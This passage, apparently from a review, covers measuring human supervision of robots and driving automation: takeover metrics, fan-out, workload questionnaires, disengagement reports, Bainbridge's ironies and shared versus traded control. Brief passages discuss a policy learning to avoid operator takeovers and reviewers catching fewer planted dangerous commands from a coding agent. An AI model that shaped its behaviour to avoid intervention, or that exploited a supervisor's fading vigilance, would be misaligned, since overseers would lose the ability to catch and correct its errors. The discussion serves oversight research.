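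Tests with help available show how well the trigger works, because a robot that fails to request help usually fails the task. In these tests, ThriftyDAgger succeeded in 20 of 20 attempts at the peg task, compared with 12 without the disagreement measure and 18 without the risk measure. LazyDAgger, an earlier method that requests help when it predicts that the human would act differently, succeeded in 11. HG-DAgger, where the person was watching, also succeeded in 20.

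#### Training the trigger

A fixed rule for when the agent asks for help can miss danger or request help when none is needed. Xue, An and Yan give examples of both from simulated driving in *Policy Optimization Under Imperfect Human Interactions with Agent-Gated Shared Autonomy*. A trigger based on uncertainty did not request help while the car was pointing the wrong way, because a dangerous place stops being unfamiliar after a few visits. Another trigger, trained to copy human takeovers, requested help when the car was safe, probably because people had been overcautious near hazards.

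AGSA trains a separate gating agent to decide when to request a human takeover. After each request, the human judges whether it was justified, drives for a few steps, and then rates this takeover against the previous one. The gating agent learns from these judgements. The learning agent receives a reward of −1 for the step just before a request and 0 for its other steps, and never trains on the human's actions. Of the methods here, AGSA depends least on the quality of the human's driving. It uses takeovers to get the car out of trouble and assumes that people are better at judging driving than at driving.

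The researchers tested this on students with little or no experience of the simulator and added random delays to the controls. AGSA needed human attention on 7,900 of 20,000 training steps and reached a test success rate of 0.40. Two methods that required the human to watch throughout reached 0.17 and 0.19. Participants also reported much less concentration and anxiety with AGSA, but an older machine-triggered method scored nearly as well on both, so most of the reduction probably comes from not having to watch throughout.

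Once trained, AGSA's cars averaged 5.78 safety violations per test episode, compared with 3.90 for the better of the two watched methods, although a car that gets further has more chances to hit something.

A further experiment, which used programs in place of humans, shows that the choice of trigger can greatly affect performance. The researchers kept AGSA's learning agent but replaced the gating agent with the uncertainty rule. The average score fell from 94 to 81 on a simulated one-legged hopper and from 118 to 18 on a two-legged walker.

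AGSA still needs a person to judge whether each request was justified, but that person never sees the moments when the machine should have asked and didn't. Someone who is watching can catch those. Kelly and colleagues describe an earlier method, Confidence-Based Autonomy, in which the learner asks for help when its confidence is low and the teacher can also step in at any time, though stepping in is only useful while the teacher is watching.

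## Measuring how much work is left for the human

A log of takeovers understates the human's work because it omits the time spent watching the robot. HACO's supervisor steered for 28% of the training steps but had to watch the road for all 50 minutes.

The human's work falls into four kinds. *Acting* means giving the machine commands. *Watching* means following what the agent does and judging whether to step in. *Switching* means moving between watching and acting, or from one robot to another, which includes reaching for the controls and working out what the agent was trying to do. *Recovering* means fixing whatever went wrong before the person took control.

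An operator's actions are easy to log because the machine receives them as commands. The same log records recovery as more actions. It doesn't record watching, and few researchers count it. Saunders and colleagues did, using a labour formula for blockers that includes every observation the overseer makes, even the safe ones.

### What a takeover log can measure

Ai and colleagues calculate three figures for each episode $e$. Let $h_t$ be 1 when the human controls the robot at step $t$ and 0 otherwise. The takeover count, takeover fraction and takeover duration are

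$$K_e=h_0+\sum_{t\ge1}(1-h_{t-1})\,h_t,\qquad F_e=\frac{1}{M_e}\sum_t h_t,\qquad D_e=\frac{1}{f}\sum_t h_t,$$

where $M_e$ is the number of steps in the labelled stages of the task and $f$ is the number of steps per second. The count rises by one each time the human gains control, however long they keep it.

To follow one operator over several rounds of training, they also use a cumulative share, which pools every step up to round $r$:

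$$F^{\text{cum}}_r=\frac{\text{steps under human control in rounds }1\text{ to }r}{\text{all steps in rounds }1\text{ to }r}.$$

*WHIRL*, the robot-hand system in *How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?*, uses a rolling fraction over the last five episodes instead:

$$\rho_k=\frac{\sum_{i=k-4}^{k}u_i}{\sum_{i=k-4}^{k}T_i},$$

with $u_i$ the steps under human control in episode $i$ and $T_i$ its length. Long episodes count for more. Suppose four episodes of 100 steps need no help, and the human controls half of a fifth episode of 600 steps. The rolling fraction is 300/1,000, or 30%, whereas the plain average of the five fractions is only 10%.

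The cumulative share changes slowly because it always includes the early rounds. In a study by Ai and colleagues, three people with different amounts of experience each trained a robot arm to hang mugs, over three rounds of 25 episodes. Their cumulative shares fell from 16.1% to 11.8%, from 34.6% to 19.9% and from 16.4% to 14.7%. If all episodes were equally long, the second operator's share averaged about 12.6% over the last two rounds, since $(34.6+2\times12.6)/3\approx19.9$, which is a larger improvement than the cumulative figure shows.

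### The trends in two recent systems

Between the first and fourth rounds of the main I3L experiment, the number of takeovers per episode fell by 63.4% and their total duration by 72.0%, so the average takeover became roughly a quarter shorter. The takeover fraction fell by 69.5%, slightly less than the total duration, which suggests that the episodes also got a little shorter.

These averages cover eight tasks, two of them in simulation. In those two, the person only pressed a key to start and stop each correction, and a planning program moved the robot. The measured "takeover duration" therefore includes time when no person was steering.

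An average over the whole episode also doesn't show when the human has to step in. In a book-packing task, takeovers became much rarer during the stage where the robot picked up the books, but a peak remained when it had to line up both grippers with the handles of a basket. An operator who knows about this peak can prepare for it, but still has to watch the rest of the episode.

*WHIRL* trains a network to predict whether the operator will be in control at the next step, then discourages the policy from taking actions that make operator control likely. When the robot learned to pull open a drawer, the rolling fraction finished at 1.8%, compared with 11.3% for a version without the predictive model. On the three picking tasks, both versions reached zero, but *WHIRL* got there sooner.

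One operator supervised every run, took over only when the hand was about to leave its workspace or had lost hold of the object, and gave back control as soon as the danger had passed. Following this fixed rule makes the comparison fairer, but the operator knew which version was running and each version trained only once per task, so the size of the reduction is uncertain.

### Equal fractions with different workloads

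Two episodes can have the same takeover fraction and feel completely different to the person at the controls. Take two episodes of 1,000 steps, at ten steps a second:

| | One takeover of 100 steps | Twenty takeovers of 5 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Takeover fraction | 10% | 10% |
| Total takeover duration | 10 seconds | 10 seconds |
| Takeover count | 1 | 20 |
| Average length of a takeover | 10 seconds | Half a second |
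| Time the person may have to watch | 100 seconds | 100 seconds |

The second episode has twenty times as many switches. *FleetScape* (2026), a study of pilots supervising fleets of drones, allows five seconds for regaining awareness of the situation whenever a pilot takes manual control. As a rough estimate, switching would therefore take five seconds of the first episode and all 100 seconds of the second. A person who is already watching the robot needs much less time per switch, but the total time still depends on the number of switches and not on the fraction.

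The operator's workload also depends on the equipment. An I3L operator's hands rest on small motorised arms that copy the robot's movements, so they are already in roughly the right position when a touch of the grip transfers control. *WHIRL* starts every takeover from the robot hand's current pose and adds only the movement the operator's glove has made since then. The people operating humanoid robots in *ROVE* had no such help, so their takeovers began with hesitation.

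The way the log is processed can hide switching altogether. Ai and colleagues leave out takeovers shorter than 15 frames, which is half a second on their robots. With this filter, an episode with 20 takeovers of five frames each would count as having none. This can't happen on their real robots, because the human keeps control for 0.3 or 0.5 seconds after letting go, but it could happen if someone used the filter on a system that returns control to the agent sooner.

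### Neglect time and fan-out

When a robot can call for help, the person doesn't have to watch it all the time, and it becomes useful to ask how long they can leave it alone. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, call this the *neglect time*, $NT$. It is how long the robot keeps working at an acceptable level after the user's attention has moved elsewhere. The *interaction time*, $IT$, is how long the user then needs to get it going again, including the time spent thinking. From these they define robot attention demand, the fraction of the user's time that one robot takes up, and fan-out, the number of such robots one person could run:

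$$RAD=\frac{IT}{IT+NT},\qquad FO=\frac{1}{RAD}=\frac{IT+NT}{IT}.$$

If a robot has a neglect time of 60 seconds and an interaction time of 20 seconds, the demand is 20/80, or 0.25, and the fan-out is four robots. The operator helps robot A for 20 seconds, then B, C and D for 20 seconds each. When the operator finishes with D, A has worked alone for 60 seconds and needs help again.

Definitions of fan-out vary slightly. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) describes it as autonomous time divided by interaction time. That would be three here, one fewer because this definition leaves out the robot the operator is helping. The paper cites a simulated search task in which adding robots brought diminishing returns after about eight.

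Measured fan-out can be much lower. *Plan or not* (2014) reports 2.30 for a search-and-rescue robot that could plan and 1.66 for one that couldn't, which correspond to demands of 43% and 60% of a person's time.

### Why fan-out is an upper limit

The four-robot schedule works only if each robot needs help exactly when the operator becomes free, but in practice robots often need help at the same time. If neglect and interaction times vary randomly around the same averages (following exponential distributions, the usual textbook assumption), queueing theory gives an average wait of about 21 seconds per request. The operator is still idle about 21% of the time, because at some moments no robot needs help and at others three do.

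Requests can also arrive together when they share a cause. When a power cut knocked out traffic signals in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's driverless cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). Emergency dispatchers called the company 31 times to get cars moved, and one call was on hold for 53 minutes. Staffing based on the average number of requests would not have prepared the company for that day.

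The formula also assumes that switching between robots takes no time. If the operator needs five extra seconds to understand each robot's situation, the interaction time becomes 25 seconds and the fan-out drops to 3.4. Olsen and Goodrich expect switching time to grow with the number of robots, since the operator has to choose among more of them and remember more about each. They think it is probably the main limit on fan-out, however capable the robots are.

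Fan-out also overstates how many robots are worth running when there isn't useful work for all of them. If a search area contains two targets, a third robot adds nothing. Nor does raising fan-out always get more work done. Running the robots at half speed might double the neglect time to 120 seconds and raise the fan-out from four to seven, but seven robots at half speed do only as much work as three and a half at full speed.

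An estimate in *Reverse to Advance* (2026) shows how far logs from one robot can be stretched. The researchers recorded how long a person had to steer while one robot practised each of four tasks. For placing a test tube, it was 42 seconds out of 1,365. Multiplying by ten gives the share of one operator's time that ten robots would take up:

$$\rho_{10}=10\times\frac{42}{1365}\approx30.8\%.$$

For the other tasks, the figure was between 8.5% and 23.6%. The researchers did not run ten robots, and they warn that such averages do not limit waiting times or the number of simultaneous alerts. The figures also cover only steering, so they apply only if the robots reliably detect when they need help.

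Robots can reduce crowding by deciding whether a request is worth making. *Cooperative Queuing Policies for Effective Human-Multi-Robot Interaction* (2018) models the operator as a queue that robots can decline to join. A robot that declines saves the operator an interruption but risks failing without help, so a drop in requests doesn't necessarily mean the robots need less help.

### The NASA Task Load Index

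Logs record little about the human's watching or frustration, so researchers ask about them, usually with the NASA Task Load Index questionnaire. After a task, participants rate six things on scales that convert to 0–100: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration, and how badly they think they performed. In the original version, participants also choose which item mattered more in each possible pair, and these choices set the weights used to average the ratings. Many studies skip that step and report the unweighted average, called the raw score.

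The raw score can hide large differences in the kind of work. Someone watching a robot might rate mental demand 85, physical demand 5, time pressure 40, effort 60, frustration 20 and performance 30. Someone steering it might give ratings, in the same order, of 40, 60, 50, 40, 20 and 30, which also average 40.

Zhou and colleagues reported raw scores alongside the share of time that people spent steering, which makes it possible to see whether the two fall together:

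| Who controls the arm | Simulation: time steering | Simulation: workload | Real arm: time steering | Real arm: workload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 100% | 49.0 | 100% | 53.8 |
| Fixed blend | 46.5% | 53.1 | 45.4% | 38.5 |
| Angle-based blend | 42.9% | 31.1 | 43.0% | 41.2 |
| Takeover | 32.2% | 32.2 | 44.3% | 36.2 |

On the real arm, people steered for less than half the time and reported 23% to 33% less workload. In simulation, the fixed blend also cut steering by more than half, but the workload score was slightly higher than without help, probably because the blend cancelled pushes against the robot model. The paper's headline figure, a 20.8% reduction in workload in simulation, is an average over all three methods, including the fixed blend, which didn't reduce workload.

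Part of the drop in the workload score on the real arm may have come from people succeeding more often rather than working less hard. The takeover rule raised their success rate by 43 percentage points. If their performance ratings had improved by the same amount and nothing else had changed, the raw score would have fallen by about 7 points. It actually fell by 17.6.

The very experienced user with quadriplegia had the opposite result on the real arm. His workload score was 27.5 when steering alone and between 36.7 and 44.2 with assistance, even though he finished faster with it. In simulation, takeover lowered his score from 39.2 to 25.0 and angle-based blending lowered it to 28.3, but the fixed blend raised it to 68.3. Having no practice with the assistance and not knowing which method was active may have made it more tiring for him to use.

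Liang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Affective Shared Autonomy*, also found higher workload ratings with assistance. Thirty people used two remote-controlled arms, first to put blocks in a cup and then to put test tubes in a rack. Ten worked without help, ten received help triggered by the geometry of the task, and ten received help triggered by a program's estimate of their emotional state. On a scale from 0 to 10, average mental workload in the first task was 4.3 without help, 5.9 with the geometric trigger and 6.2 with the emotional one. The gap was smaller in the harder test-tube task, where the averages were 7.4, 7.9 and 8.0.

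Liang and colleagues attribute the early difference to the effort of learning how the assistance behaves. Participants concentrated so hard on the camera picture that they missed the pop-up messages announcing help, and some ended up working against the robot. The assistance itself created this switching work. But the groups were made up of different people, ten in each, and there were no significance tests on these ratings, so the differences could also come from who happened to be in which group.

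A questionnaire filled in after the task can't show when the workload was high. The answers also depend on memory and on what the person is used to, as the experienced user's low score for unaided steering suggests. Liang and colleagues changed the questions and the scale, so their scores aren't directly comparable with Zhou's.

### Secondary tasks and physiological signals

A more direct way to find out how much attention a robot leaves free is to give the person something else to do. Olsen and Goodrich suggest mental arithmetic, or counting birds along the robot's route. If people count more birds while the robot arrives just as quickly, it must be taking less of their attention. With a measured neglect time and an estimate of free time $FT$, the formula for attention demand can be turned around to estimate the interaction time:

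$$IT=\frac{NT\,(1-FT)}{FT}.$$

A neglect time of 60 seconds and free time of 75% give $60\times0.25/0.75=20$ seconds, as in the four-robot example. Olsen and Goodrich point out that a test score does not really measure free time, so the result can be used to compare two interfaces but not to state how many seconds either one takes.

In *Plan or not*, the extra task was a set of puzzles, and participants lost half a question's points for a wrong answer, to discourage guessing. Their accuracy and the time they spent on the puzzles both differed significantly depending on whether the robot could plan. The ThriftyDAgger study used a card game for the same purpose as the puzzles.

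The method's main weakness is that the extra task takes attention away from the robot, which changes the monitoring it is supposed to measure. A participant who cares more about the puzzles than the robot will appear to have plenty of free time. On a real road, asking a safety driver to do arithmetic could be dangerous.

Physiological signals such as heart rate, breathing and eye movements can be measured without interrupting the operator and can show changes from one second to the next, but they are hard to interpret. A faster pulse may come from mental effort, physical effort or excitement, and even knowing which would not show whether the operator is looking for the right danger.

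Liang and colleagues' model combined video of the face with pulse, breathing and arm movements to recognise states such as focused, frustrated and tired. Participants later watched recordings of themselves and labelled how they had felt. The model's predictions matched those labels 25.9% of the time, and models using only the face or only the body's signals did worse. Since participants were focused for most of the task, a program that always predicted "focused" would probably have scored higher. Some people looked tense when they were concentrating well, and others smiled when they were confused.

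The same estimates triggered the assistance once a person had appeared distressed for at least a second. People helped this way labelled 79.2% of their recorded moments as focused or happy, compared with 71.4% for the geometric trigger and 56.7% without help. Because the estimates were often wrong, this is weak evidence that detecting emotions caused the improvement.

### Why a falling takeover rate is ambiguous

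A takeover happens when the agent does something that seems to need correcting and the supervisor notices and decides to act. The rate can therefore fall because of a change in the agent, in the tasks or in the supervisor. Suppose a supervisor makes 18 takeovers in the first session and 9 in a later one:

| Session | Serious errors | Share caught | Takeovers | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
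| First session | 20 | 90% | 18 | 2 |
| Later, with a better agent | 10 | 90% | 9 | 1 |
| Later, with easier tasks | 10 | 90% | 9 | 1 |
| Later, with a less attentive supervisor | 20 | 45% | 9 | 11 |

The takeover log is identical in all three later sessions. Where the tasks were easier, the errors will return as soon as the work gets harder. Where the supervisor was less attentive, the agent has not improved, and more than five times as many errors go uncorrected as in the first session. Long periods without errors also make people worse at noticing them.

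Growing trust is harder to judge. A nervous supervisor may often take over when the agent would have managed, and dropping those takeovers saves work without causing harm. But the measurements then change without any change in the robot. Olsen and Goodrich found that users who trust a robot less intervene sooner, which shortens its neglect time. If greater trust lengthened the neglect time from 60 seconds to 100, the calculated fan-out would rise from four to six.

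Supervisors also differ from the start. In the mug-hanging study, the cumulative share after the first round was about 16% for two operators and nearly 35% for the third, before the robot had learned from any of their corrections. Some of that difference must come from how readily each person steps in and how long they keep control.

Testing the agent without help removes the supervisor's habits from the comparison. Ai and colleagues did this with randomised starting positions, and the large rise in unaided success is good evidence that the robots improved. With the takeover pedal switched off, *WHIRL* opened the drawer in 19 of 20 attempts, compared with 15 for the version without the predictive model. The gap could be chance, but *WHIRL*'s high success rate makes it unlikely that the policy had reduced takeovers simply by attempting less. That was possible because *WHIRL* learns to avoid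 whatever tends to make its operator step in. Its designers kept the prediction out of the task reward because past takeovers reflect the operator's habits and attention as well as danger.

Testing the agent without human help measures how good it is, but not whether the supervisor would still catch its errors. Measuring that requires planting errors and counting how many the supervisor stops. In Anthropic's test of its coding agent, people refused planted commands less often later in a session, although the commands were meant to be clearly dangerous throughout. Anyone looking only at the number of refusals could have wrongly taken the drop as a sign that the agent had become safer.

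### Disengagement reports from self-driving tests

The best-known public record of takeovers comes from California. From 2014, the state required companies testing self-driving cars on its roads to report every *disengagement*. A disengagement occurred when the self-driving system switched off because it had detected a failure, or when the test driver had to take control for safety. In a driverless car, it meant switching the system off for the safety of passengers or the public. The state's motor vehicle department published the results every year, and journalists and analysts often used them to rank companies by miles per disengagement.

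The California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles* (2026) says that disengagement reports are not meant for comparing companies. A company that tests on quiet suburban roads will have fewer disengagements than one that tests downtown, and one that tells its drivers to take over at the slightest doubt will have more. Every disengagement also adds one to the total, whether a driver taps the brake out of caution or the driving system shuts down. In October 2021, a rounding error caused such a shutdown in a Pony.AI test car, which hit a street sign within 2.5 seconds.

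The miles and disengagements of a company's best-performing cars also disappeared from the record when it moved them from testing into service, because the rule applied to cars operating under testing permits but not to those under deployment permits, which allow a commercial service. The report for December 2024 to November 2025 covers just over 9 million test miles, nearly half of them without a driver. Waymo, which has a deployment permit, drove 61.5 million miles in California between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025.

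On April 28, 2026, California adopted rules that end the reports. In *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), the California DMV announced that some of the rules took effect immediately and that others would follow over the coming months. Companies must now report system failures, cars that get stuck in traffic, crashes and total miles driven for both test vehicles and commercial services. They must report hard braking only for test vehicles.

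The new data still include takeovers, but companies only have to report those in which a test driver responds to a system failure, meaning a malfunction that prevents the system from driving reliably. They no longer have to report a takeover if the system was working normally and the driver stepped in because a cyclist looked too close. The new count should depend less on how nervous the driver is, but it may miss cases where a working system was about to make a bad decision.

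Hard braking means slowing by at least 3 metres per second, at more than 5 metres per second squared for half a second or longer, on a road with a speed limit of 35 miles per hour or more. It is easier to compare over time than takeovers because it is identified from the car's own measurements and doesn't depend on anyone's decision to intervene. However, a car can brake hard for good reasons, and it can also make a serious mistake without braking.

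The reports on stuck cars come closest to measuring human work. They cover driverless cars that stop in a traffic lane and can't continue until someone collects them or drives them away, in person or remotely. The company has to state how many minutes the car was stationary and what was tried before a person took over. But the new rules also recognise remote assistants, who advise a car or give it a new goal without driving it. A car that continues after a remote assistant helps would not count as stuck, even though the assistant had to stop what they were doing, understand the scene and respond.

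## What assistance does to attention, skill and the sense of control

Automation tends to leave people with rare, difficult tasks that come with little warning, such as when a remote assistant has to help a stuck car. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, described this problem in 1983 for industrial plants and autopilots.

### Bainbridge's argument

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) argues that automation makes people worse at watching the machine and taking over when it fails. Operators still have to do both when an engineer who thinks people are unreliable automates as much of their work as possible. They also keep whatever tasks the engineer couldn't work out how to automate.

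Taking over requires physical skill. Experienced plant operators move a process smoothly to a new level with a few well-timed actions, while beginners overcorrect and make it swing around the target. These skills fade without use, so an expert who has spent years watching an automatic controller may have become a beginner again. After taking over, that person can't easily tell whether an odd reading comes from the fault or from their own clumsy correction. Takeovers also happen mostly when something has already gone wrong, which calls for more skill than normal operation.

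It also requires knowledge, which people build up by trying things and seeing the results, and recall more easily if they use it often. Bainbridge mentions a worry that the automated plants of the time relied on the skills of staff who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation of operators would never acquire those skills.

Even a skilled operator needs to know what the process is currently doing. Manual operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it, but someone responding to an alarm has to act before developing that understanding.

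Watching is harder than it looks. Experiments from around 1950 showed that even highly motivated people can't keep their attention on a display where almost nothing happens for more than about half an hour. An alarm can replace the watching, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a written log doesn't solve this, because people can copy down numbers without taking them in. If the company installed a computer because it makes better decisions than people do, the operator has no good way to judge whether a particular decision is right.

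Bainbridge argues that the most reliable systems may need the largest training budgets because they give operators the least practice. She suggests letting operators run the process by hand for a short time in every shift, or practise on a simulator, although simulators can't reproduce unforeseen faults. For failures that develop within seconds, she says the plant needs a dependable automatic response that doesn't rely on the operator. If engineers can't provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she thinks they shouldn't build the plant.

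The evidence that automation erodes skill is weaker than the claim's popularity suggests. De Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink (2022), in *Shared control versus traded control in driving*, found mostly correlational evidence. In one flight-simulator study, short-haul pilots flew better by hand than long-haul pilots, who make fewer landings, but the two groups also flew different types of aircraft. A proper test would need one group to give up manual control for a long time, which few people would agree to.

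Older laboratory work suggests what such a test might find. In 1958, Ammons and colleagues taught people to hold a model plane steady against disturbances, then brought some of them back after one or two years without practice. They were worse at first but recovered in about 15 minutes. Other studies found that people forget step-by-step procedures faster than this kind of continuous steering. A 15-minute refresher is practical for a pilot before a flight but not for a driver who has to take the wheel within seconds.

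### Seeing a hazard and acting on it

In "Level 2" driving, the car steers and controls its speed while the driver watches the road and remains responsible, which puts ordinary people in the position of Bainbridge's plant operators. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* (Lee, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2026) tested 48 experienced drivers in a moving simulator at the University of Leeds. Each made four town drives of about nine minutes, two by day and two after dark, with and without automation. Every drive included three hazards and three false alarms that began the same way, such as a pedestrian who walked up to the road and stopped.

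The drivers knew that the automation didn't respond to hazards. Eye-tracking glasses showed that they first looked at the real hazards about equally early whether or not the car was driving itself, but they braked or steered later when it was. The table gives their average timing relative to the moment the hazard became real, for example when the pedestrian began to cross.

| Hazard | Driving manually | Supervising, hands off | Delay |
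|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian from the left | 0.58 s before | 0.39 s after | 0.97 s |
| Pedestrian from the right | 0.02 s after | 0.66 s after | 0.64 s |
| Oncoming car turning across | 1.64 s before | 0.59 s before | 1.05 s |

At the simulated speed of 30 miles per hour, a car travels another 13 metres during a delay of 0.97 seconds. A system that only checks whether the driver's eyes are on the road would not detect this delay.

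The instructions may have caused some of the delay. The researchers asked drivers to keep the automation on as much as possible, and touching the brake switched it off, so braking early as a precaution went against the instructions. When driving manually, they could slow down a little for a pedestrian who might step out, and they did react more often to the pedestrians who never crossed.

Nine minutes with an event every minute is also much less monotonous than Bainbridge's half-hour in which nothing happens. Lee and colleagues describe a longer simulator study by Greenlee and colleagues, in which drivers pressed a button whenever they saw a hazard during a 40-minute drive. Overall, supervising drivers did about as well as those driving manually, but their performance fell more steeply as the drive went on, and they became worse at telling hazards from harmless events. *Audiovisual messages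 may improve the processing of traffic information and driver attention* sets out one explanation, which is that supervising is too undemanding to keep people alert.

Researchers disagree about how much keeping hands on the wheel matters. *Asynchrony of directional auditory warnings and visual information* cites studies in which drivers using hands-off systems looked less at the centre of the road and at places where danger was likely. German studies that compared hands-off with hands-on systems, summarised in *Test procedure for the evaluation of partially automated driving HMI*, found that hands-off driving did not impair visual attention. Both could be true if attention shifts when the car starts steering and changes little when the driver then lets go. However, in another experiment that Lee and colleagues cite, hands-on drivers reacted faster when the automation failed without warning.

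### How long a takeover takes

Some cars let the driver read or watch a film until the system requests a takeover. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026) reviewed 100 articles on how drivers respond in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*. They measure takeover time from the request to the driver's first deliberate input, usually turning the steering wheel more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal more than 10% of the way.

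Across 520 cases in the literature, drivers took an average of 2.72 seconds to take over, but the averages of the studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. In 1,143 takeovers reported by four car manufacturers, the average was 1.14 seconds. Age, traffic, urgency and what the driver was doing beforehand can all affect takeover time, and results from simulators can differ considerably from those in real cars.

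An average is also a poor basis for deciding how much warning to give, because a few people take far longer than the rest. If nine of ten drivers need 2 seconds and the other needs 10, the average is 2.8 seconds, but even a 4-second warning is too short for the slowest driver.

A driver may touch the brake before understanding the situation. Researchers recommend warning times of 5 to 15 seconds. When Liang, Calvert and van Lint subtracted the takeover times in those studies, an average of 6 seconds remained, more than twice the average takeover time of 2.65 seconds. Drivers therefore need much of the warning time to work out what is going on and steer properly. But if the warning comes very early, a driver who sees nothing wrong may dismiss it as a false alarm.

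Cars that require constant supervision may give almost no warning before the driver has to take over. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles* describes tests of two real cars in situations their steering systems couldn't handle. One car issued a takeover request an average of 0.56 seconds before leaving its lane and the other 0.47 seconds, so a driver who waits for the request will almost certainly be too late.

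In the simulator study *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction*, 32 drivers faced a similar failure when the automation reached its limit in a bend. All of them crossed into the oncoming lane. They needed 1.18 to 1.74 seconds to start steering, partly because they first had to get their hands back on the wheel. In a second test, the emergency system braked for no reason. Drivers could cancel the braking by pressing the accelerator, but 25 of the 32 failed to do so, although half the group had received the kind of explanation found in a real car's manual.

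### Sharing control or trading it

In all these experiments, the driver and the automation took turns. De Winter and colleagues call this traded control and use "shared control" only when both do the same task at the same time. Shared autonomy includes both. Blending the person's and the agent's commands is shared control, and giving the person full control of the arm through a gamepad is traded control. The three researchers debated the choice between shared and traded control for ten years, and they still disagree in the paper.

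Abbink argues for haptic shared control, in which a motor gently turns the steering wheel toward the path the automation has chosen, and the driver can feel the push and follow or resist it. Because the driver never stops steering, Abbink expects them to stay alert, keep their skills and learn by feel where the automation is weak. In a 2008 simulator experiment by Flemisch and colleagues, the automation failed without warning just before a bend. Drivers with haptic shared control stayed in their lane, while all those who had been supervising the automation went off the road.

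De Winter replies that a total failure just before a bend is very rare, and that the everyday benefits are tiny. On a narrow simulated road, drivers strayed an average of 7.4 centimetres from the centre of the lane with haptic help and 8.7 without. They also drove faster with help, at 113 kilometres per hour instead of 106, which offsets some of the safety gained. The system's push on the wheel can be too weak to feel, leaving drivers unsure whether the system is on. Drivers who want to change lanes while the automation is keeping them in one have to steer against it.

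De Winter's best evidence concerns emergencies. In a 2020 simulator study by Bhardwaj and colleagues, the automation steered around a pedestrian. Using the study's results, de Winter estimates that if the automation chose correctly 99% of the time, 1,000 such emergencies would lead to about 10 collisions with the automation steering alone, 55 with strong haptic guidance and 228 with weak guidance. Guidance leads to more collisions because it still depends on the driver steering well.

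Each side has picked the kind of emergency that supports its case. Flemisch's drivers had to step in when the automation endangered the car, while in Bhardwaj's study the automation had to keep the driver from hitting a pedestrian. The better design overall depends on how often each situation arises on real roads, which a simulator can't measure. Abbink would exclude emergency systems from the comparison, arguing that nobody stops watching the road because the car has emergency braking. De Winter calls this a debating trick, but on attention alone Abbink seems right, because an emergency lasting a second or two can't show whether a supervisor's mind wanders over an hour.

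Petermeijer argues that traded control suits simple roads where the car can give plenty of warning, and that shared control suits busier roads where the automation makes mistakes without warning. On a test track, Petermeijer and colleagues had the same automation steer too close to a parked car under both arrangements. Drivers preferred shared control, although they had to push against the wheel to correct the steering. Petermeijer also notes that there is little evidence for Abbink's central claim. After months of use, a driver might keep both hands on the wheel while thinking about something else.

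Many learned copilots keep the pilot active but give no physical feedback when they change a command. In Lunar Lander, for example, the keys or joysticks don't move, so the pilot may take a good landing as proof that their own command was right. Switching control with a clear signal avoids this confusion, but the pilot again becomes an idle supervisor while the copilot is in control.

This confusion is also bad for learning. Abbink expects shared control to preserve skill, but de Winter cites research on movement learning in which physical guidance didn't help people learn and sometimes held them back.

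### Helping people without stopping them from learning

*Proximal State Nudging* (PSN) is an attempt to build a copilot that keeps people safe while they practise and leaves them better at doing the task alone. It borrows an idea from the psychologist Lev Vygotsky, that people learn most from tasks just beyond what they can manage by themselves. The copilot estimates how much a learner could gain from being in each state $s$ by comparing the expected reward with and without help:

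$$\phi(s)=\mathbb{E}[R\mid s,\ \text{assisted}]-\mathbb{E}[R\mid s,\ \text{alone}].$$

Suppose a learner driver scores 95 alone on a straight and 97 with help. The difference is 2, so there is little left to learn there. In a hopeless skid, the scores might be 5 and 10, and the difference is again small. On a fast bend where the learner scores 40 alone and 85 with help, it is 45. The copilot converts these differences to a scale from 0 to 1, then looks a few steps ahead and scores each possible path $\tau$ of $T$ states:

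$$J(\tau)=w_1\,\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=0}^{T-1}\phi(s_i)+w_2\,R(\tau).$$

With the two weights equal, as in the experiments, it searches for paths that are both instructive and good driving. It also helps less where there is more to learn, reducing the assistance weight from $\alpha$ to $\alpha(1-\phi)$, where $\phi$ is the learnability. At a starting weight of 0.8 and a learnability of 0.75, the machine's share of the command falls to 0.2, and the learner can see the effect of their own steering.

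The formula measures where help makes a difference, which may not be where people learn. If the copilot can recover from a skid that no beginner could, the difference is large, but the beginner may learn nothing from watching.

In Lunar Lander, the students were learning programs. Those that practised with PSN flew better unassisted than those that practised with the 2018 copilot, ordinary blending or an older method designed to protect learning. They even flew better than those that practised alone, and crashed far less during practice. The researchers then recruited 60 people, mostly university students, and gave 30 a racing task and 30 a parking task in a driving simulator. In each task, ten people practised with PSN, ten with blending at an assistance weight of 0.8, and ten alone.

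The racers drove two laps of a simulated two-mile track without help, then two practice laps with PSN, with blending or alone, and then two more laps without help. Lap times improved about five times as much after practice with PSN as after blending, but they improved significantly more after solo practice than after PSN. The PSN group did better than the solo group on smoothness and on similarity to an expert's driving, and both assisted groups had less than half as many collisions during practice as the solo group. The researchers suggest that people practising alone concentrated on speed and neglected everything else.

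In the parking task, PSN compared eight places from which to begin the final manoeuvre and guided the driver to the one with the highest estimated learnability. After four practice attempts, the PSN group improved more than the other two groups in both parking time and collisions. The differences were clear mainly when the car started at an angle the drivers hadn't seen before, and the headline figure of gains up to seven times those from blending comes from these starts. During practice, the PSN group had less than 60% as many collisions as people parking alone, but the blending group had even fewer.

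A ratio like seven to one can look dramatic when the smaller number is close to zero. The ratio would be the same if PSN saved a driver seven seconds and blending saved one, or if they saved 0.7 and 0.1 seconds. Each group also had only ten people. PSN both steers people toward instructive situations and helps them less there, and the experiments can't separate the two effects, so reducing the help alone might have been enough.

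The sessions lasted about an hour, and the final test came soon after practice. The results are good evidence that the kind of assistance affects how much beginners learn in the short term. Bainbridge worried about experts losing their skill over years, which would take a much longer study to test.

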